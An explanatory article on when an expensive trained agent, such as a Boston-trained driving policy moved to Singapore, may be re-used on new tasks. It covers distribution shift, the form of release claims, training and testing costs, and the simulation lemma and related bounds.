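# Re-using expensive trained agents: when a model may be safely released to new tasks

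## What does it mean to re-use a trained agent, and what makes a task new?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a sequence of actions. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, programs that play games and language models that operate other software are all agents. Large agents are so expensive to train that developers would often rather re-use one than train another. Re-use means giving a trained agent a task outside the ones it learned, with or without changing the agent. Release is the decision to let it perform that task where its actions have real consequences. A released agent can cause harm that an agent tested in a simulator cannot, so whoever releases it needs grounds for expecting it to do well and behave acceptably on the new task.

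### A driving policy moves from Boston to Singapore

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, took recordings of human drivers in Boston and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then ran it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left and the roads have a different layout. The network is the agent's policy: the rule by which it turns observations into actions. Ten times a second it receives the car's own speed and goal, along with nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges, and it puts out a small change of position and heading. (The simulator supplies these facts directly. There is no camera image to interpret, so the example leaves out a hard part of real driving.)

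A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, and here it lasts nine seconds, or about 90 decisions. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. Wang and colleagues used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. They used these rewards to train the policy further for Singapore, but the earlier imitation training did not use them. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less.

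The unchanged Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of Singapore rollouts. A car that just held its speed did so in 19%, so the Boston training helped. A fair benchmark is a bit below 100%, because recorded human drives reached the goal only 88% of the time after the researchers converted them into the simulator's coarse actions. Most of the policy's failures (36% of all rollouts) involved driving off the road. About 4% of rollouts involved a collision, and in 20.5% the car ran out of time without doing either.

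### What a task is, formally

The usual mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process. In the version that Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use, with some letters changed, it has seven parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, \rho, r, \gamma, H)$$

- $S$ is the set of states. A state holds everything that bears on what happens next: the road layout, the signals, the position and speed of every vehicle.
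- $A$ is the set of actions, here the possible changes of position and heading.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this depends only on the present state and action, with no need for the history.
- $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the starting states.
- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for a step.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps in by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal worth 1 that the car reaches after six seconds (60 steps) adds about 0.55 to the return.
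- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.

The score of a policy $\pi$ on the task is its expected return, the average over all the rollouts that could happen:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Nobody observes this average directly. Testers estimate it from a finite number of rollouts.

A real car receives only what its sensors pick up, not the full state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a set of observations and a function that produces them from the state. This makes it easier to describe fog, which can change everything the cameras record without changing the road or the destination.

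On this definition, "driving in Singapore" is a family of tasks. Wang and colleagues treat a city as a probability distribution over tasks, where each task is a randomly drawn piece of the map with randomly drawn starting positions and goals for the vehicles on it. A task can then be new in two ways. A Boston junction that the training data happened to miss is a new draw from the same distribution, so tests on other randomly chosen Boston junctions are direct evidence of how the agent will perform there. A Singapore junction comes from a different distribution. This difference is called distribution shift, and it makes the Boston tests much less informative.

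### How a task can be new

Any part of the definition can change between training and use.

| What changes | Part of the definition | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards | A policy that learned to reach a destination must now also park for deliveries |
| Dynamics | Transition probabilities | Ice on the road, or a heavier vehicle |
| Sensors | Observation function | Fog, darkness, or a camera in a different place |
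| Starting conditions | Starting states | Streets and junctions of a kind that Boston lacks |
| Other agents | Transition probabilities, or further players | Drivers who merge and give way by other customs |
| Length | Horizon | A twenty-minute trip after nine-second training episodes |

The table mostly follows how Kirk and colleagues treat driving. They list a new location under starting states, which makes sense because the road layout is part of the state, and a car that starts in Singapore starts on Singapore's roads. But a change of city usually affects more than one row of the table. Moving from Boston to Singapore changes the road layout, the side of the road and the habits of other drivers. Wang and colleagues moved a policy the other way, from Singapore, where it was trained, to Boston. One of its cars drifted into the left-hand lane, which carries oncoming traffic in Boston, and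 hit another car head-on within four seconds.

Other drivers are hard to classify because they respond to the agent. Mathematically, one can include them in the transition probabilities, as Kirk and colleagues point out, so that a car pulling out is one more thing that might happen next. In Wang and colleagues' main results, the same policy controls every moving vehicle, so each car meets only others that drive as it does, and switching to human traffic would be a further change of task.

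A policy that is reliable over a training episode can often fail on a longer task. At ten decisions a second, a twenty-minute trip requires 12,000 decisions, compared with 90 in a nine-second training episode. If a policy got through each nine-second stretch 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole trip, about 133 stretches, only 26% of the time.

It is hard to predict from the description of a new setting how much worse a trained agent will perform there. In *CORAL* (2026), a policy trained in one town of the driving simulator CARLA succeeded in 99% of attempts there and in at least 93% in four towns it had never seen, but in only 68% in its worst town. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a model that drives from sensor data and was trained only on recordings from Boston. Its collision rate was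 0.01% in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village. The last three are all districts of Singapore, and the worst has five times the collision rate of the best, so even "Singapore" may be too coarse a description of where a policy will be used.

### Four kinds of re-use

The simplest way to re-use a trained agent is to leave its network's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer. It is attractive for safety because every earlier test was run on the same policy, though the results may not hold on the new task. Kirk and colleagues note that verifying or auditing a policy is likely to be expensive and will probably have to be repeated after each update.

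Fine-tuning continues the training on new data or a new task. Wang and colleagues built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, filled it with copies of the Boston policy, and trained them by having them drive among one another. A penalty discouraged the new policy from abandoning actions to which the old one gave high probability, so it kept its human-like habits except where the new streets required different driving. Success rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the saved version used. The result is a different policy, and the Boston evidence does not automatically apply to it. Some methods adapt the model during use, which makes fine-tuning harder to distinguish from re-using a policy unchanged. *Coordinating Perception and Planning* describes one that cut the One-North collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%, but the policy on the road may no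 longer be the one that testers examined.

A developer can also combine several policies, for instance one for motorways and one for city streets, with a selector that decides which of them drives. Another option is distillation, which trains a new network to imitate older ones. The evidence for combining trained models is limited. Patil and Ghofrani (2026), in *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning*, screened 570 records and kept 15 empirical studies, of which 12 concerned transfer or distillation, one an ensemble of models and two the pooling of updates from separately trained agents. Good results occurred mostly where the old and new tasks shared a lot of structure, or where the method had an explicit way to limit or stop the re-use of an ill-fitting source. A single reviewer did the screening, as part of a master's project, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The combination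 needs its own evidence, because a bad selector can make the system drive badly even when each policy is sound.

Finally, the agent can be used inside a larger system that may overrule it. The usual safeguard is a fallback, a simpler and trusted behaviour that takes over when the agent should not act, such as stopping at the roadside. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks the ones that fail. The release claim then covers the whole system, including the checking layer. Traffic laws change at borders and Waymo's layer relies on AI, so a new city may be a new task for that layer too.

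### Performing well and behaving well

A performance expectation sets a required level of success or return. A behavioural expectation sets a requirement on how the agent acts, such as never passing a stopped school bus, whatever its return. Adding penalties to the reward does not make the two equivalent, because return is averaged over rollouts and successes can offset violations. For example, with the Boston–Singapore rewards and no discounting, a policy that arrives cleanly in 99 of 100 rollouts and crashes without arriving in the other has an average return of 0.9825. This is higher than the 0.98 for a policy that arrives in 98 and waits until time runs out in the other two.

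Waymo's cars in Austin met a performance expectation and failed a behavioural one. The company claimed in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its fleet had more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That is its own figure, and an average over everywhere it drives. Texas law meanwhile requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, relayed the school district's count of 19 documented incidents in which the cars had driven past. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. A very good crash record and a broken rule can sit together in one fleet. (An agent can also keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal with it, which researchers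 call goal misgeneralisation.)

The reverse happened in San Francisco that same month, when a power failure put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask for confirmation before going on. By the company's count they got through some 7,000 dark signals, but Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that some taxis froze and caused jams. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when unsure. The cars that froze kept to the cautious rule but failed at transport. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the company's remedy, an update to make its cars cross such junctions more decisively. Blocking a street is also bad behaviour if somebody has written that expectation down, so the simulated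 Singapore runs are a cleaner case. The 20.5% of rollouts that timed out there broke no rule about collisions or road edges, but the car never arrived.

### Why end-to-end training makes re-use harder to justify

Developers of self-driving cars traditionally split the work into parts. One component locates the car on a map, others detect road users and predict their movements, another plans a path, and a controller steers along it. End-to-end training replaces all or most of these components with one model that turns raw observations into actions.

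When a driving system is divided into separate components, some of the old test evidence still applies to a new task. If a car moves from Boston to Singapore, its steering controller still has to follow a given path to within a few centimetres, whichever side of the road it drives on, so the controller's earlier tests remain valid. The engineers can concentrate on the map, the prediction of other drivers and the planner. An end-to-end network, by contrast, may rely on any regularity in the Boston data, and there is no record of which ones it uses, so the new evidence has to cover all of its behaviour. Existing practice is poorly suited to such networks. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) notes that the vehicle-safety standard ISO 26262 assigns requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list, and that it needs adapting before it can cover machine learning.

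Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), writing for Wayve, a company that builds learned drivers, dispute in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* that safety requirements are a special problem for learned driving. They point out that checking each part separately doesn't show that the whole system is safe, because predicting other drivers depends on what one's own planner will do, and early errors carry through to later parts. A detector with fixed categories may misread a pedestrian who is walking a bicycle and still pass every test written in those categories. They also expect a learned driver to transfer to new places with relative ease, provided its internal representation generalises. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise predicts that part-by-part assurance will reach its limits in fully autonomous vehicles. These arguments weaken the case for modular systems but don't make one for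 end-to-end systems, since a learned driver might move to a new city more easily and still be harder to prove safe there.

As a compromise, Waymo trains its model end to end but has it produce explicit objects and road elements along the way, which other software can check. Its head of onboard software said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting otherwise, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo. Public evidence cannot settle the question yet because, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it consists mostly of benchmark results and includes little that could serve as a certificate for deployment.

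### The form of a release claim

A claim that an agent is fit for release has to specify the tasks it covers, the performance or behaviour to expect on them, and the evidence. It should also identify the version of the policy, since an update can make the claim invalid. For vehicles, the tasks are often defined by an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work. The evidence may be presented in a safety case, which Waymo (2023) describes as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads, with the supporting results.

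Schnitzer and colleagues give the same form a statistical shape. Let $D$ be the distribution of tasks and $B$ the required expected return or success rate. Their certificate states that

$$\Pr\left[\Pr_{\mathcal{M} \sim D}\big(J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \geq B\big) \geq 1 - \varepsilon\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

The inner probability is over the new task, and the outer one is over the random test results. If $B$ is a 90% success rate, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the certificate means that, with 99% confidence, the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of new tasks from $D$. The certificate can also cover a behavioural rule if each rollout scores 1 when the agent keeps the rule and 0 when it breaks it. It assumes that the test tasks were sampled from the same $D$ as the tasks the agent will meet after release.

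The evidence for the fine-tuned Singapore policy supports only a narrow claim. On a test set of 800 nine-second scenarios from one dataset of Singapore driving, simulated with every moving vehicle under the same policy, it reaches its goal in 87% to 94% of rollouts. Wang and colleagues don't make the broader claim that it can drive in Singapore. They write that they aren't claiming the policy is ready for deployment, and that any real use would need further validation, safety monitoring and compliance with local traffic rules.

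## What does training a large agent cost, and when does re-use save money?

The amount of money that re-use saves varies enormously. Reproducing one game-playing system would have cost about $3.2 million in computing, while one training run for a driving policy in 2025 cost less than $8,000. Re-use is worthwhile only if the saving outweighs the cost of any extra testing the re-used agent needs and any added risk that it fails.

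### What training has cost

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) estimates the cost of replicating AlphaStar, a system that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft. Its developers trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips. At $8 per TPU-hour, this comes to $3,244,032. The estimate excludes tuning and evaluation, so a team that still had to find settings that work would pay more.

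OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, took longer to train. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day.) At the peak, 1,536 GPUs updated the network while other machines played the games it learned from. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

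Other kinds of agent have also taken weeks or months to train. Agarwal and colleagues mention a controller for stratospheric balloons that took 40 days of large-scale training. They also mention a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, whose developers trained policies for several months and rarely started one from scratch. Researchers who use a language model such as GPT-3, they point out, build on the existing model and almost never retrain it.

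Driving has since become much cheaper to train, at least in a simplified form. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that fills its maps with up to 150 road users at a time, all controlled by one policy. This is called self-play because the policy learns by dealing with copies of itself. A full training run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The stated cost is under $5 per million kilometres at public cloud rates, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

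The network is small, with six million parameters compared with OpenAI Five's 159 million. Like the Boston policy, it receives data on nearby vehicles and lanes directly from the simulator. The $8,000 covers only the computing for one run, not salaries, earlier attempts or building the simulator.

### How OpenAI Five avoided twenty restarts

OpenAI Five's task kept changing during its ten months of training. The game's publisher released new versions, and the team added game features and redesigned the network. The usual response to such a change is to start again. Berner and colleagues instead used a method they called surgery. They converted the old network into one that fitted the new inputs or layers and played as well as before, and then continued training. In the simplest case, the new policy $\hat{\pi}$ has to give every action the same probability as the old policy $\pi$ did:

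$$\hat{\pi}(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

If engineers add an input to the network and set every connection from it to zero, the network's output stays the same at first. The network can then learn to use the new information with further training. With some other changes, the engineers could only approximately preserve the network's output.

Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty surgeries. They moved the agent to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against the world champions, which left no time to train another. To find out how much time surgery had saved, they later trained a fresh agent, Rerun, on the final version of the game and code. By their account this took two months, so twenty restarts would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. This probably overstates the time saved, because they concede that they would have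 made fewer changes if each had meant a restart. The dates they give for Rerun, 18 May to 12 June 2019, also span less than four weeks, and at that pace twenty restarts would have taken about 16 months.

Rerun also played better. It used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower skill. Nobody could have trained Rerun in 2018, though, because the final code and settings came from the ten months of work. Surgery was worthwhile while the task was still changing, but once the task had settled, training a new agent was cheaper and produced a better player. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the environment is ready and well understood from the start.

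### What Agarwal and colleagues saved by building on old agents

Large projects already re-use agents, but each improvises its own method. Agarwal and colleagues want researchers to re-use agents routinely and to study the practice properly, partly because those without an industrial budget can't afford to train large agents from scratch.

The main tests used ten Atari games, including Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. A DQN, an early type of deep-learning game player, had already trained on 200 million frames of play and was then fine-tuned with a newer training algorithm and smaller updates. After 20 million more frames, it matched a DQN trained from scratch on 400 million. On one GPU, the fine-tuning took a few hours, compared with a week for training from scratch. Only somebody who already has the old agent gets this twentyfold saving. Including the old agent's original training,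 the total is 220 million frames, a little over half the 400 million used from scratch.

Fine-tuning keeps the old network's design, which limits how far the agent can improve. Agarwal and colleagues therefore developed QDagger, a method for passing skill from an old agent (the teacher) to a new one of a different design (the student). The student first learns from recordings of the teacher's play. It then plays for itself, learning partly from its own rewards and partly by imitating what the teacher would have done. The weight on imitation shrinks during training, so the student can eventually do better than its teacher. With 10 million frames, a fortieth of what the teacher used, students beat their teachers in 75% of runs.

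Re-use doesn't automatically save anything. None of the five other methods in the comparison outperformed the teacher within that budget, and the performance of some collapsed once the teacher's influence ended. Agarwal and colleagues used between 700 and 855 GPU-days on the comparison, enough to train a DQN from scratch at least a hundred times, so the saving goes to people who can use the recipe afterwards.

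On the balloon task, new agents trained for 10 to 12 hours on one TPU. None of those that started from scratch matched the old controller. With the old controller as teacher, one new design matched it and another beat it, but fine-tuning the old controller worked best. The result was less clear for a simulated running humanoid. Re-use gave a new agent a head start equal to 10 to 12 hours of GPU training, but the new agent ended up no better than one trained from scratch, and prolonged fine-tuning made the old agent worse.

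These experiments are good evidence that old training can speed up new training. The evidence about moving an agent to a different task is much weaker, because in most of the experiments the agent stayed on the task it had already learned. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a successor may inherit biases or other undesirable traits from the earlier system.

### Comparing the full costs

Let $A$ be the cost of adapting the old agent and $N$ the cost of training a new one. Let $T$ be the cost of testing, $p$ the probability of a serious failure in service, and $L$ the loss if that failure happens. Re-use is cheaper if

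$$A + T_{\text{old}} + p_{\text{old}}L \;<\; N + T_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{new}}L$$

In a hypothetical case, a company can train a new agent for $10 million or adapt its old one for $0.2 million, so re-use saves $9.8 million. Testing costs $5 million either way, and a serious failure would cost $500 million. The new agent has a 1% chance of such a failure.

| Hypothetical costs, in $ million | New agent, 1% failure risk | Old agent, 2% failure risk | Old agent, 4% failure risk |
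|---|---|---|---|
| Training or adaptation | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Expected loss from failure | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Total | 20.0 | 15.2 | 25.2 |

With equal testing costs, the break-even point is the saving divided by the loss:

$$p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} = \frac{9.8}{500} \approx 2\%$$

Re-use costs more than it saves if it adds more than about two percentage points to the probability of a serious failure. This limit applies to all copies of the agent combined, over their whole period of service. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, that means an added failure probability of at most about 1 in 51,000 per car.

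Nobody knows these probabilities precisely before release. If tests can only place the old agent's probability between 1% and 6%, re-use could save a lot of money at 1% but lose a lot at 6%. A cautious owner would use the upper figure in the calculation. The owner might then pay for more testing to narrow the range, which would reduce the saving.

The comparison also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the whole loss. If the company would pay only $100 million of the $500 million, and the people it injures or their insurers would bear the rest, its private break-even point rises to 9.8%. It could then save money by taking a risk whose expected cost to everyone combined exceeds the savings. Some behavioural expectations should not be part of this calculation, such as a law that requires cars to stop for school buses, which still applies when breaking it would be cheaper.

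### Why money already spent is no evidence of safety

The comparison excludes the old agent's original cost because the company has already spent that money. Counting it as a reason to keep using the agent is the sunk-cost fallacy. Treating the expense as evidence that an agent is reliable is also a mistake, and probably a more tempting one.

Expensive training often does make an agent better at the task it trains on. OpenAI reported that the version of OpenAI Five that played the champions won 99.9% of its games against the previous summer's version, which had far less practice. But the agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players choose between, and ten months of practice with those is poor evidence of how well it would play the other hundred. It also had weaknesses in the game it had trained on. OpenAI opened it to the public within a week of the championship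 match, and 29 of the 3,193 teams that played it won. A later agent, Rerun, surpassed it using a fifth of the computation.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that driving policies trained by large-scale self-play adapted too closely to copies of themselves and did worse among other kinds of traffic. Training for another billion kilometres with the same copies probably would not fix this.

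When training is expensive, there can be less evidence about the agent. Berner and colleagues write that the size and expense of each OpenAI Five experiment made it impractical to investigate every detail, and that they kept many settings for historical reasons. OpenAI Five was also a single training run, so it is hard to know how much of its behaviour was due to chance. At Gigaflow's prices, a team could train ten policies from different random starting points for under $80,000 and see how much they differ.

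### Why each new task brings another testing bill

The hypothetical company paid $5 million to test whichever agent it chose. The old agent had already passed its tests, but it needed new ones because the earlier tests covered only the old task and, if the company fine-tuned the agent, only its policy before fine-tuning.

Some earlier spending carries over, such as the software that runs the tests and the staff's experience with it. The new task still needs its own maps and scenarios, realistic local traffic, and people to interpret the results, which can be laborious. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on one benchmark of recorded street scenes, they examined each of the policy's 187 collisions. They judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, the simulated traffic had driven into the car or the scene had begun with a collision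 already under way. A simulation of a new city will have its own flaws, and somebody has to separate them from the agent's mistakes.

Cheap training can also make testing the larger expense. Distelzweig and colleagues report that PufferDrive, a fast simulator for training driving policies, runs about 9,000 times as fast as nuPlan, an established simulator for testing them. They built tests that run inside PufferDrive and take a fraction of the time. But a policy tested in the simulator where it trained can pass by relying on the simulator's errors. Tests in an independent simulator or on real roads are slower, and cheaper training doesn't reduce their cost.

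### How a high replacement cost creates pressure

Suppose the old agent fails a few tests on the new task, and there are too few runs to tell whether the added risk is 1% or 4%. A company that could train a replacement for $8,000 has little reason to dispute the result. If a replacement would cost $10 million and cause many months of delay, the company has a strong motive to call the failures unrepresentative or to keep testing until the average looks acceptable.

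Replacement cost is a legitimate factor in the decision. If a new agent cost $50 million instead of $10 million, the break-even point in the hypothetical case would rise from about 2% to about 10%, and a company that bore the whole loss could defend accepting the extra risk. But replacement cost doesn't affect how likely the old agent is to fail, so it shouldn't affect how anyone interprets the test results. The company can reduce the risk of this mistake by setting the pass mark before testing starts and letting people who aren't responsible for the training budget decide whether the agent passes.

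A deadline adds to the pressure to re-use an agent. Eight days before the championship, OpenAI could either play with the agent it had or not play at all, and the worst possible outcome was a lost match. A self-driving taxi company that has announced an opening date in a new city may have just as little choice, but a failure there could injure passengers.

### When a new agent is the better choice

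Faster simulators keep making it cheaper to train a new agent. With *GPUDrive* (2024), researchers could train agents in 15 hours, on fairly accessible hardware, to reach 95% of their goals across 1,000 traffic scenarios. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator from the company Applied Intuition that handles 2.8 million agent-steps a second on eight GPUs, where one agent-step is one decision by one road user. The paper lists the Gigaflow simulator at 530,000, which would make the new one about five times as fast. But Gigaflow's paper claims 4.4 billion steps an hour, or about 1.2 million a second, so the real gain may be closer to twofold. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues used their simulator to train a driving policy from scratch on 16 GPUs, without any recordings of human drivers.

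Suppose instead that, at these prices, a new agent costs $8,000 to train, while a failure still loses $500 million and testing costs the same for either agent. Even if adapting the old agent were free, re-use would be the worse choice if it raised the probability of failure by more than 0.0016 percentage points, or about 1 in 62,500. Hardly any affordable test could detect a difference that small. The saving on training is then too small to matter, so the company should pick whichever agent is less likely to fail. That will often be a new agent trained for the new task, but it could be the old one if it has a long record in similar conditions.

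A low published training cost doesn't guarantee that another team can get the same result for the same money. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for the Estonian city of Tartu, where the researchers eventually hope to deploy. They trained new policies on a detailed map of the city, as cheap training should allow, but the policies did not reach Gigaflow's level. Gigaflow's success may depend partly on know-how that the $8,000 doesn't cover.

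The low cost figures also come from policies that are given the positions of vehicles and lanes directly. An end-to-end driver works from camera images, and its much larger network makes every training step more expensive. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) describe training such a network by self-play and trial and error alone as prohibitively expensive. They first trained a small teacher, with 2.7 million parameters, for 25 billion steps on vehicle and lane positions. The large network then learned to imitate the teacher from simple rendered images, which took only 150 million steps. In a separate trial with a lighter image-based network, imitation needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than trial and error to reach the same driving score.

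To move the large network from rendered images to real cameras, Rowe and colleagues retrained only the part that interprets images and kept the part that plans the route. Retraining both lowered the driving score from 18.5 to 15.8 in one comparison. A developer may therefore do best to keep one part of an agent and retrain another. The same cost comparison applies to each part, but the developer has to pay to test the whole agent, because a planner that worked well with the old image-reading part may not work well with the new one.

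## When does theory guarantee that an unchanged agent will perform on a new task?

Testing a re-used agent can cost more than training it did, so a mathematical proof that the agent will still perform would be valuable. Such proofs exist for new tasks that differ from the old one in limited ways, such as slightly different dynamics or a new goal in the same environment. But the owner has to know how the tasks differ, which is easy for a small grid on a screen and nearly impossible for city traffic.

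### Small changes in dynamics

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in their work on exploration, bounds how much a policy's expected return can change when a task's dynamics or rewards change slightly. The original and changed tasks must have the same states and actions. The lemma holds for any policy, so the owner of a large neural network can use it without understanding how the network works.

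Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the two tasks' expected rewards in any state. Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between their next-state probabilities, again in any state. Total variation distance is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $d = 0.01$, at least 99% of the probability leads to the same next states in both tasks. With $V(s)$ as the policy's expected return from state $s$ in the old task and $\hat{V}(s)$ in the new one, the lemma is

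$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, include a short proof that compares the tasks one step at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap in return from any state. It has three parts:

- The rewards on the first step differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
- Up to $d$ of the probability leads to a different next state. Returns lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this changes the expected return by at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$.
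- Where the next states match, the tasks can still diverge later, which adds at most $\gamma\Delta$.

Therefore $\Delta \leq \varepsilon + \gamma d/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

With a discount of 0.99, the return is at most 100. If the total-variation change is 0.001 per step, the lemma limits the shift in return to 9.9. A change of 0.01 raises that limit to 99, which leaves almost no guarantee. A change of 0.1 raises it to 990, about ten times the maximum return.

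That last figure is impossible, so the lemma must be overcounting. It treats a share $d$ of the probability as going wrong afresh at every step, even in rollouts that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track the share that the two tasks still have in common after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-d)^t$. This gives a smaller bound:

$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

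| Total-variation change per step | Largest shift, original lemma | Largest shift, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound is possible. In the old task, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the new task, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward, so its expected return falls from 100 to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that sharper analysis won't yield better guarantees, and that developers will have to train their simulators differently.

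Small changes in a task's dynamics do more damage when the task is long. Without discounting, a change of 0.001 per step can reduce the return of a 90-step driving episode by at most 4.3% of its maximum. On a twenty-minute trip of 12,000 steps, the same change can reduce it by up to 92%. Changes in reward matter much less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. At a discount of 0.99, a reward change of 0.01 per step shifts the return by at most 1 point out of 100.

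An owner can also use the lemma when deciding whether to train a replacement. If the old agent was the best possible on its own task, it falls short of the best possible agent on the new task by at most twice the bound. For $d = 0.001$, a replacement could gain at most 18 points out of 100.

To apply these results, the owner must know $d$ for every state, including states the agent hardly ever enters. Someone with two small simulators could calculate it, but nobody has transition probabilities for real traffic. Between Boston and Singapore, $d$ is probably close to 1 in many states because drivers keep to opposite sides of the road. The survey describes later, more realistic versions of the lemma that average the error over the states in recorded data. For an unchanged policy, however, the relevant states are the ones it would enter in the new city, and the owner would have to start testing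 the policy there to record them.

### Other ways to measure the distance between tasks

Total variation distance does not account for how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a car in a simulator without randomness stops after exactly 20 metres, and on a slightly wetter road it stops after 20.01 metres. These are different states, so $d = 1$ and the simulation lemma gives no guarantee, even though the change is trivial.

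The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far the probability has to move, which here is one centimetre. Turning it into a guarantee requires Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionally small change in the output. Suppose the policy's expected return changes by at most $L$ points for every metre of difference in the car's position, and the new dynamics displace the car by at most $w$ metres per step. With unchanged rewards, the same one-step argument gives

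$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma L w}{1-\gamma}$$

If $L = 2$ and $w = 0.01$, the return can shift by about 2 points out of 100. But $L$ has to hold everywhere, and one centimetre can separate a car that passes a parked lorry from one that hits it. If the return drops by 50 points over that centimetre, $L$ is 5,000 and the bound is useless.

Small displacements can also grow. An error of one centimetre per step adds up to 90 centimetres over 90 steps if the dynamics preserve distances. If each step also stretches the existing error by 5%, the car ends up about 16 metres off. The owner would need to know this stretching factor for the car, the surrounding traffic and the policy together. An end-to-end policy may react abruptly to a small change in a camera image.

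Bisimulation metrics, which Ferns and colleagues introduced in 2004, combine rewards and dynamics in a single distance. Lobel and Parr note that they can even compare tasks with entirely different sets of states. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. In a common form, the distance between states $s$ and $u$ is

$$D(s,u) = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(u,a)| + \gamma\, W_D\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid u,a)\big) \Big)$$

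Here $W_D$ is the Wasserstein distance with $D$ as the distance between states. Because $D$ appears on both sides of the equation, a computer has to start from a guess and update it until it converges. Each update involves an optimisation problem for every action and every pair of states. Twenty vehicles, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, need 80 numbers, so even if each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{80}$ states. Developers can train a neural network to estimate the distances instead of computing them exactly, but then they need a guarantee about the network's errors.

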